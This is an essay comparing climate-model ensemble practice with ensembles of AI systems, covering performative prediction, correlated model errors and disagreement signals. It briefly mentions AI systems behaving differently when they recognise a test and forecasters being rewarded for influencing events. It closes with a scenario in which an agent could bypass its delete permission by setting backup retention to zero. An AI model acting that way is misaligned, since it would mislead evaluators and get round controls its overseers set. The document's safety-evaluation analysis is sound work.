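Economists worried about forecasts that affect their own subject long before language models existed. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could react to a public forecast in ways that made it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls the same year, replied that a correct public forecast could exist even if people reacted to it.

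*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their argument. Let *P* be the published forecast and *R*(*P*) the outcome once people have reacted to it. A correct forecast is a value *P*\* for which *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*. If the outcome is a percentage, *R*(*P*) is at least *P* when *P* is 0 and at most *P* when *P* is 100. If *R* also has no jumps, the two must be equal for some *P* from 0 to 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several quantities at once.

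The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later also limited the result, finding that in economies with uncertainty a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Consider a forecast of the percentage of a bank's customers who will withdraw their savings next month. Suppose that 20 percent would do so anyway, and that each percentage point in a published forecast frightens another half a percent into joining them:

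outcome = 20 + 0.5 × published forecast.

Suppose ten models forecast the percentage of a bank's customers who will withdraw their savings in a given month. The models were trained on months when nobody published a forecast, and they all predict 20 percent, which is exactly right for such months. But each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to withdrawals, so when the bank's regulator publishes the figure, 30 percent of customers withdraw their savings. If the developers retrain the models on this result and publish a forecast of 30 percent, 35 percent withdraw. Publishing 35 percent leads to 37.5 percent, and the error halves each time. Only a forecast of 40 percent would be correct once published, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40.

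The unanimous forecast of 20 was wrong, although no model was wrong about its data. An eleventh model trained in the same way would also have given 20. The forecast of 40 is accurate, but the forecast itself causes half of the withdrawals. Anyone who judged the models by that accuracy would overestimate how much information about the bank they contained.

Agreement might also change how people react. If ten matching forecasts frighten customers more than one does, the multiplier of 0.5 might rise to 0.8. Publishing a forecast of 20 would then lead to an outcome of 36, and the only self-consistent forecast would be 100, with every customer joining the bank run. Traffic forecasts usually have the opposite effect, since drivers avoid a road where they expect a jam.

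### Stable forecasts and good ones

Machine-learning researchers now study this problem as performative prediction, a term Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Performative Prediction*. In one of the paper's examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of outcomes, but here the outcomes depend on which model people use.

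Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when people act on the forecasts of a model with settings θ. The model is performatively stable if no other settings would give a smaller average error on outcomes drawn from *D*(θ). Retraining a stable model on those outcomes would not change it. In the bank run example, only the forecast of 40 is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes do not react too strongly to changes in the model. In the bank example, the multiplier must be less than 1. If it were 1.5, forecasts would go from 20 to 50 to 95, and retraining would make them worse. The proof also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. Real customers may stop listening to forecasts after a false alarm, or pay more attention after one comes true, and either would change *D*.

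A stable forecast can still be a poor one, as Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point less likely if it is higher, so no single forecast matches the probability it produces. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and very slightly more is still right on average, and someone checking the record could find almost no fault with it. But these forecasts predict the event no better than one can guess a coin toss. Publishing 0 percent would be far more accurate, because the event would then be only 1 percent likely.

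A forecaster judged only on accuracy would therefore do best by pushing the event towards certainty, whether or not that helped anyone. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise finds that methods for reaching a stable model can settle on the model with the largest error. If an AI system can behave strategically, rewarding it for accurate forecasts could end up rewarding it for influencing events.

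### Three AI models and a human forecasting community

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study from May 2026, examined shared error in AI forecasts and whether AI influences human forecasts. It asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all since settled. The study graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25.

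The best of the three models scored 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the combined forecast of the Metaculus community. On average, all three overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points. Some of the answers were probably in the models' training text, and without the questions where this seemed likely, the scores were 0.212 and 0.100. The models are now old, so the gap may not hold for current ones.

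The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The study concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, but the usual formula gives a slightly lower figure:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3/2.54 ≈ 1.2.

As the number of models with this correlation grows without limit, the formula's result approaches 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Under these assumptions, asking a hundred similar models would add hardly anything to asking three.

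Part of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could have foreseen. If two forecasters each give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, neither has made a mistake, yet their errors have a correlation of 1, because the same toss decides both. The study did not separate the effect of unforeseeable events from that of biases the models share.

To look for AI influence on people's forecasts, the study used 179 questions that were already open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It compared the community's forecasts from before that month with those from February 2023 onwards. The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the AI models' forecasts, but also towards the right answers. After allowing for the move towards the right answers, a difference of 10 percentage points between the models and the community was associated with a shift of only 0.23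 points towards the models. The uncertainty range was from 0.27 points away from the models to 0.73 points towards them, so the study detected no influence.

This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because a study of this size would detect an effect as small as the one estimated only 23 percent of the time. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced, and their combined forecast is a kind of median, so a few people copying an AI system would barely move it. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so they could only stand in for the chatbot forecasters might have consulted then.

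The influence may have run mainly from people to the models. Before ChatGPT, the community overestimated probabilities on largely the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. The models may have learned these tendencies from people's writing, although five subjects are too few to settle it. If so, a person who checks a forecast against several AI systems may be comparing it with forecasts that share the same human bias.

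### The objection that climate projections change policy

Climate projections are also meant to influence people. Perdomo gives them as an example because they shape policies that affect future weather. If a projection of severe warming persuades governments to cut emissions, the warming may never come, so climate science would also seem to have a moving target.

Reactions to a climate projection affect the climate through emissions, which the projection already takes as a condition. If governments abandon the RCP6.0 emissions path, that does not show the projection for RCP6.0 was wrong. Scientists can later run the same model with the actual emissions and compare the result with the observed climate.

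Forecasts of epidemics are harder to separate from the reaction to them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast of a disease's spread can lead to drastic public health measures that then make the forecast look wrong. A forecaster can state what would happen without new measures. But people may also stay at home voluntarily after reading the forecast, so checking it requires modelling their behaviour as well as the disease.

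The objection holds for forecasts of which emissions path the world will take. That path depends on politics and technology, and a scenario that makes a rapid transition look affordable could help bring that transition about. If several integrated assessment models projected the same peak year for emissions, their agreement would have much the same weakness as agreement among AI systems about the economy.

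Some forecasts about AI can be separated from people's reactions to them as cleanly as climate projections can. Developers can project how well a network of a given size will predict text after training on a given amount of data, and publishing the projection will not change the result of that training run. But a forecast of how many firms will replace staff with AI can affect the outcome, because managers who read it may replace staff to avoid falling behind.

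## Which climate practices still work for AI systems

Climate scientists have worked with imperfect ensembles for decades, and many of their methods do not treat agreement as proof. They give some models more weight than others, allow for near-duplicates, treat the range of results with caution and look for evidence outside the ensemble. Each practice works only under certain conditions. AI systems do not meet some of these conditions, but they meet others better than climate models do.

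### Weighting models instead of counting votes

For years the IPCC gave every model's projection equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". Parker explains that it was hard to say how much better one leading model was than another at a given prediction. Equal weights also spared the IPCC from marking any country's flagship model as inferior. But some modelling centres submit several versions of one model, and equal weighting then counts such a centre several times.

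Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, gave more weight to models that matched observations and less to models that resembled one another. Let *D*ᵢ be the distance between model *i*'s results and the observations, and *S*ᵢⱼ the distance between the results of models *i* and *j*. The weight of model *i* is proportional to

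exp(−(*D*ᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + the sum, over all other models *j*, of exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)).

The constants σ_D and σ_S determine what counts as close. A model at distance σ_D from the observations has a numerator of 0.37, and one twice as far away has 0.02. The denominator reduces the weight of duplicates. If three models match the observations equally well, but two are identical and the third is very different from both, the identical models each get a quarter of the total weight and the third gets half.

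Brunner and colleagues measured performance on five features of the climate from 1980 to 2014, including the temperature trend and how much temperature and air pressure varied. A model may match one of these by luck but is unlikely to match all five that way. Making σ_D too small would give nearly all the weight to a few models and make the projected range too narrow, so they chose it by treating each model in turn as if it were the real climate and checking whether the weighted range contained that model's future. This test cannot reveal an error that all the models share, because the model standing in for the real climate has the same error.

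For a scenario with very high emissions, weighting the 33 models reduced the projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7°C. Some of the models that projected the most warming had matched the past poorly.

Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that 27 percent of the CMIP6 models had a higher climate sensitivity than any model in the previous generation. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, called such models "hot models". Evidence from thermometer records, past climates and physical processes made such high values unlikely. In its 2021 report, the IPCC therefore stopped weighting the models equally when projecting global temperature. Its projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario.

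Hausfather and colleagues feared that researchers studying heatwaves or regional impacts would go on averaging all the models. As a shortcut, they proposed keeping only models with a transient climate response between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This is the warming a model shows by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1 percent a year, has doubled. The screen removes 40 percent of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's global figures. The hot models are still useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. Researchers can also use all the models to study what the world would be like at 2°C of warming, regardless of when that happens.

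The 2026 guidelines by Katzenberger and colleagues advise researchers to report how every model performs before weighting any of them, and to use measures that suit the question. They also warn that weighting can favour models with mainstream results, which may be similar only because the models share an ancestor. A good match with the past does not guarantee a good projection either. One study they cite found only a weak relation between how well models simulated the past and how much change they projected.

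For AI systems, questions with known answers take the place of observations. This has an advantage, since a tester can put thousands of questions to a language model in a day, whereas the Earth has only one climate history. But the answers may have been in the training text, and because of this concern, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) had only 94 usable questions for its analysis of 15 models. A program that learned to combine the models' probabilities gave larger weights to models with more independent errors (a rank correlation of 0.48), while the weights were almost unrelated to the models' own accuracy (−0.08). Nine models got negative weights, which the climate formula never assigns, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined estimate. With so few questions for setting 15 weights, these values may not hold on new questions.

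When the correct answers are unknown, a program can try to infer the weights from the pattern of the systems' answers alone. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tried this and found that allowing for shared errors did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it slightly. In one set of results the method was right 76.9 percent of the time, but its average confidence was 99.1 percent.

Weights also don't help when every system gives the same yes-or-no answer, because any positive weights give the same result. The user then needs to know how often these systems have all given the same wrong answer to similar questions. Weighting therefore carries over in a changed form, with a record of joint errors serving much of the purpose that weights serve in climate science.

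### Choosing models that differ

Katzenberger and colleagues suggest using at least five climate models. In several studies, the error fell substantially as models were added, up to about five, and slowly after that. In one study, subsets of only two or three models showed warming after a volcanic eruption, although eruptions are known to cool the climate. They add that any extra model should be at least partly independent of the others. Some climate scientists judge this by comparing the models' code. Most users of commercial AI systems cannot see the code or the training text, so they have to compare the outputs.

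Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way of doing this on 38 models. They used a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting its regularities. If two models' answers compress much better together than apart, the answers share words or structure. They compared answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then removed the similarity they could predict from versions of the answers with the characters shuffled. The remaining similarity reflected how the models arrange their text.

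Tieman and Markou selected the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible sets of five models from a pool of 38, and compared them with sets of similar accuracy on ten benchmarks. The table gives average results per 100 questions when a set answers only if enough of its members agree.

| Members that must agree | Correct answers: diverse sets | Correct answers: comparison sets | Wrong answers: diverse sets | Wrong answers: comparison sets |
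|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 28.0 | 28.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Under majority voting, the diverse sets gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than the comparison sets. They gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones. They also reached no majority more often than the comparison sets did.

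Diversity helped less when people waited for near-unanimity. When four of five had to agree, the diverse sets made fewer mistakes mainly because they answered fewer questions. When all five had to agree, the difference could be due to chance. About 5 percent of the diverse sets' unanimous answers were wrong, but that is an average over ten very different tests, so it is a poor guide to any particular hard question.

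Tieman and Markou used separate questions to identify the best model in a diverse set. That model was right 84.7 percent of the time, while the set's most common answer, whether or not a majority gave it, was right 78.1 percent of the time. Manrique and colleagues also found that a vote among models did worse than the best model on questions about Colombian law. Someone with enough test questions to identify the best model should usually rely on it and use the others as a check.

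Choosing the five most accurate models does not solve the problem either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example of a question that a mixed set of models with an average accuracy of 72 percent gets right, while a set averaging 81 percent gets it wrong because nearly all its members share the error. In simulations of two models voting together, *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that the benefit of the second model fell roughly in a straight line as the two models' errors became more dependent. But variety cannot make up for a poor model. In the same comparison, giving the second model three quarters of the votes did harm however independent its errors were.

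Choosing models for variety still works for AI systems if the user looks for evidence that they make different errors, instead of counting the companies that built them. The minimum of five models does not guarantee enough independence. In the studies that calculated how many independent models a group was equivalent to, even large groups of language models were equivalent to fewer than two.

### Treating the range as a minimum

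A climate ensemble can give too narrow a range if its models are similar in structure, if their developers fitted them too closely to the same observations, or if they all leave out an uncertain process. The IPCC has usually allowed for this by calling the central 90 percent of the model distribution only a "likely" range, as it did for RCP6.0. In 2021 it stopped doing this for global temperature. It judged that warming under the highest scenario was at least 90 percent likely to be between 2.4 and 4.8°C, but it based that range on observations and other evidence as well as the CMIP6 models.

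Treating disagreement as a lower bound on error works fully for AI systems. If two systems give different answers to a fifth of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10 percent. It could be much higher, because both may be wrong where they agree. If they never disagree, the lower bound is zero, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. However, the size of the IPCC's discount comes from expert judgement about climate models, and nobody should apply the same figure to language models.

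### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement can also point to a particular fault. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a case in which one model's El Niño forecasts stood out from the rest of an ensemble. Scientists traced the difference to a previously unknown flaw in the data used to start the forecasts. They might have missed the flaw if they had discarded the model just for being an outlier. The guidelines recommend removing such a model mainly when scientists have independent reason to think it is deeply flawed.

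*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a similar discovery: its testers had accepted a wrong translation, and found the error when they tried a second model to save money and it behaved differently on that item. The paper calls disagreement strong evidence that something is worth checking, and agreement only weak evidence of correctness.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how well disagreement picks out mistakes. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer without writing its own. The software records the probability *p* that the second model gave to each token of the answer and calculates

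surprise = exp(−average of log *p*).

The surprise is 2 if the second model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 100 if it gave every token 0.01. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong, even if the first model was confident.

Gorbett and Jana scored this signal by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer caused more surprise than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal would score 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the signal averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty scored slightly higher, at 0.78 against 0.75.

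The signal fails when the second model makes the same mistake. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy on trivia questions, the score was 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The second model can also assign a low probability to a correct answer because its wording is unusual. All seven models were small and openly available, and the second was always at least as accurate as the first, so the figures may be quite different for today's leading systems.

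Having the second model answer the question itself takes more computation but can work much better. On the mathematics problems, checking whether the two answers matched scored 0.90, while asking the second model whether the first one's answer was right scored only 0.60. Asking scored 0.52 on MMLU. A user who wants a second opinion is therefore better off asking the second system the original question without showing it the first answer.

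Disagreement as a warning carries over whole, but so does its failure to reveal shared errors.

### Judging reliability from repeated agreement

Parker describes another possible use of agreement, in which scientists look at how often models agree across many questions of one kind. If six independent models are each right 95 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, they will all agree on about 74 percent of them. If each is right 60 percent of the time, they will all agree on only 5 percent. Regular unanimity therefore suggests the models are either very reliable or very unreliable. If scientists can rule out the second possibility, they have good evidence that the models are reliable.

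Inferring reliability from frequent agreement requires an ensemble equivalent to at least half a dozen independent models. Parker cites estimates that CMIP may be equivalent to about a dozen, though she leaves open how often climate scientists will be able to use the method. Language models fall far short of this requirement, so the inference does not carry over to them. Ten copies of one model, for example, agree on everything whether they are right 95 percent of the time or 60 percent. We can still infer a lack of reliability from frequent disagreement, because systems that often split three to two on a type of question cannot all be highly reliable on it.

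Agreement between generations of models has a more limited use. When newer climate models give much the same projections as older ones, the simplifications that modellers have since removed probably did not cause the earlier results. Likewise, if an AI system's successor gives the same answer, that can show the answer didn't depend on a weakness that developers have fixed. The successor probably learned from much of the same text, though, so both systems could be repeating a mistake in that text.

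### Judging a model for a stated purpose

The hot models did well on the usual broad comparisons with past climate, and modellers considered them an improvement on the previous generation. But many did badly when researchers tested specifically how their temperatures responded to rising greenhouse gases since 1981. Parker takes this as a reason to ask what a model is good for rather than how good it is overall.

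Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) defines adequacy for purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Adequacy therefore depends on the users, their method and the circumstances as well as on the model. In one of her examples, a model predicts whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level at given places within 48 hours. It might be adequate for trained forecasters with the usual data, but inadequate with poorer data. An accurate model can also be inadequate for explaining something if its equations are too complicated for its users to follow.

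Evidence that a model is adequate for a purpose can come from how it was built. For example, a climate model that leaves out the ocean's internal movements cannot show how those movements will change. The best evidence is a direct test, in which evaluators use the model for its intended purpose and see whether it succeeds. When this is impossible, they can test it in similar situations, but success there may be weak evidence that it will succeed in the intended one. A model of how radioactive material spreads might do well over flat land but badly in the hills around a real reactor.

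All of this also applies to AI systems. The purpose has to include how people will use the system, because instructions, tools and settings can change the results a great deal, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Many everyday tasks are easier to test directly than climate projections are. Direct testing is hardest for rare events and for systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test.

When nobody can show that a model is adequate for the purpose at hand, Parker also suggests that evaluators can look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve. Climate models that can't predict a region's future rainfall may still reveal possibilities worth preparing for. Similarly, AI systems that can't certify that a product is safe may be good at finding ways it could fail.

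### Testing the process behind a result

A climate model can produce the right result because two errors cancel. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a study of CMIP6 models in which errors in cloud amount and cloud water partly offset each other, so the models' simulation of clouds' overall effect on radiation looked better than it should have. One remedy is to add up the sizes of the separate errors. If the four components of a temperature error are +2, −2, +1 and −1°C, the total error is zero, but their sizes add up to 6°C.

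Scientists can do this because each component has a physical meaning and they can measure it separately. The nearest equivalent for AI is interpretability, research that examines the numbers inside a network to learn how it produces its answers. It works best when researchers know what to look for, as they did in the experiments on planetary orbits.

Testing the process behind an answer carries over to AI systems only in a changed and weaker form, because most factual questions have no known correct process to compare with. If three systems agree that Norway withdrew a medicine, examining their internal numbers might show that all three treat the claim as true, but not whether it is true. Most users of commercial systems cannot look inside them, but they can read the reasons a system gives, or change one fact in the question and see whether the answer changes as it should. The stated reasons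 may not describe how the system reached its answer.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Climate scientists could identify the hot models because they had other evidence. A 2020 review concluded from this evidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.6 and 4.1°C. If scientists had relied only on the newest ensemble, they would have raised their estimates of future warming. Parker notes that the latest models tend to agree strongly on questions that scientists could already answer confidently from other evidence.

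Outside evidence is useful for AI only if it doesn't depend on the systems being examined. If the same systems write a program and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends using verified outcomes to settle disagreements between models, and notes that a program that passes its tests deserves only as much trust as the tests.

In mathematics, an outside check can make agreement among AI systems unnecessary. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, regardless of how many systems agree on the theorem. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since several systems could make the same mistake when translating the theorem into formal language.

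Seeking outside evidence applies fully to AI systems, and often works better for them than for climate projections. A programmer can run a program today to check whether it works, while nobody can run an experiment on the climate of the 2080s.

| Climate practice | Condition for success | Do AI systems meet it? | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by performance and dependence | Relevant observations, or questions with known answers | Often for routine questions, seldom for new ones | In changed form |
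| Choosing models for variety | A measure of difference that predicts different errors | Partly, with modest gains so far | In changed form |
| Treating the range as a minimum | Users do not take a narrow range as proof of accuracy | Yes, if users are careful | Whole |
| Using disagreement as a warning | At least one model avoids the error | Often, but not for shared errors | Whole |
| Inferring reliability from repeated agreement | The equivalent of at least six independent models | No | Not at all |
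| Judging a model for a stated purpose | A test close to the intended use | Often, but not for rare events | Whole |
| Testing the process | A known correct process and a way to observe it | Seldom | In changed form |
| Seeking outside evidence | A check that does not depend on the systems | Depends on the question | Whole |

### Five systems and one safety question

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its databases. Before releasing it, the safety team asks five AI systems whether the agent could delete the company's backups without a person's approval. Each system works separately, so none can copy another. The question concerns one version of the agent with a stated list of permissions. The systems can answer only yes or no, and all five answer no.

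To measure how strong this evidence is, the team uses its unpublished records of 200 earlier versions. Engineers had tried each version on a copy of the company's network, and half of them could delete the backups. The team now asks the five systems about all 200. They unanimously answer no for 72 of the 100 harmless versions and 6 of the 100 dangerous ones, so a unanimous no has a likelihood ratio of 12. Each system by itself answers no for 90 harmless versions and 20 dangerous ones, so if their errors were independent, the ratio for a unanimous no would be about 1,800.

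If one in ten of the versions that reach this stage is dangerous, a ratio of 12 leaves a 0.9 percent chance that this one is dangerous. Six in 100 is a small count, and if the true figure were 12 in 100, the chance would be 1.8 percent. The systems' own estimates fall in a narrow range, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, that excludes the 0.9 percent their record supports.

Two of the five systems are versions of one model, and they gave different answers on only four of the 200 recorded cases. The team replaces one of them with a system that has tended to make different mistakes. The new system answers yes, because the agent has no permission to delete backups but can change how long the storage service keeps them. If the agent set this to zero days, the service would delete them all.

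A vote would still favour release by four to one, and no reasonable weighting would reverse that. The team instead reads the reasons the other four systems gave. All four checked the list of delete permissions, but none mentioned the storage setting, much as the four learned climate models had all left out soil moisture. The team can't look inside the systems, so it adds a sentence about the storage setting to the question, and three of the four change their answer to yes.

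These answers are still untested, so an engineer sets the period to zero days on a copy of the network, and the backups disappear. If the backups had survived, the test would have ruled out only this route.

The team removes the permission and asks the five systems to list every other way the agent could cause a backup to be lost. This task suits them better because an engineer can check a false alarm in a few minutes, and a single correct suggestion is useful even if the other four systems missed it. The permission rules are short enough to write in a formal language, so a proof checker can then confirm that no sequence of permitted commands deletes a backup. The proof would not cover a fault in the storage service itself, so the company also keeps one copy of its backups on a machine the agent cannot reach.
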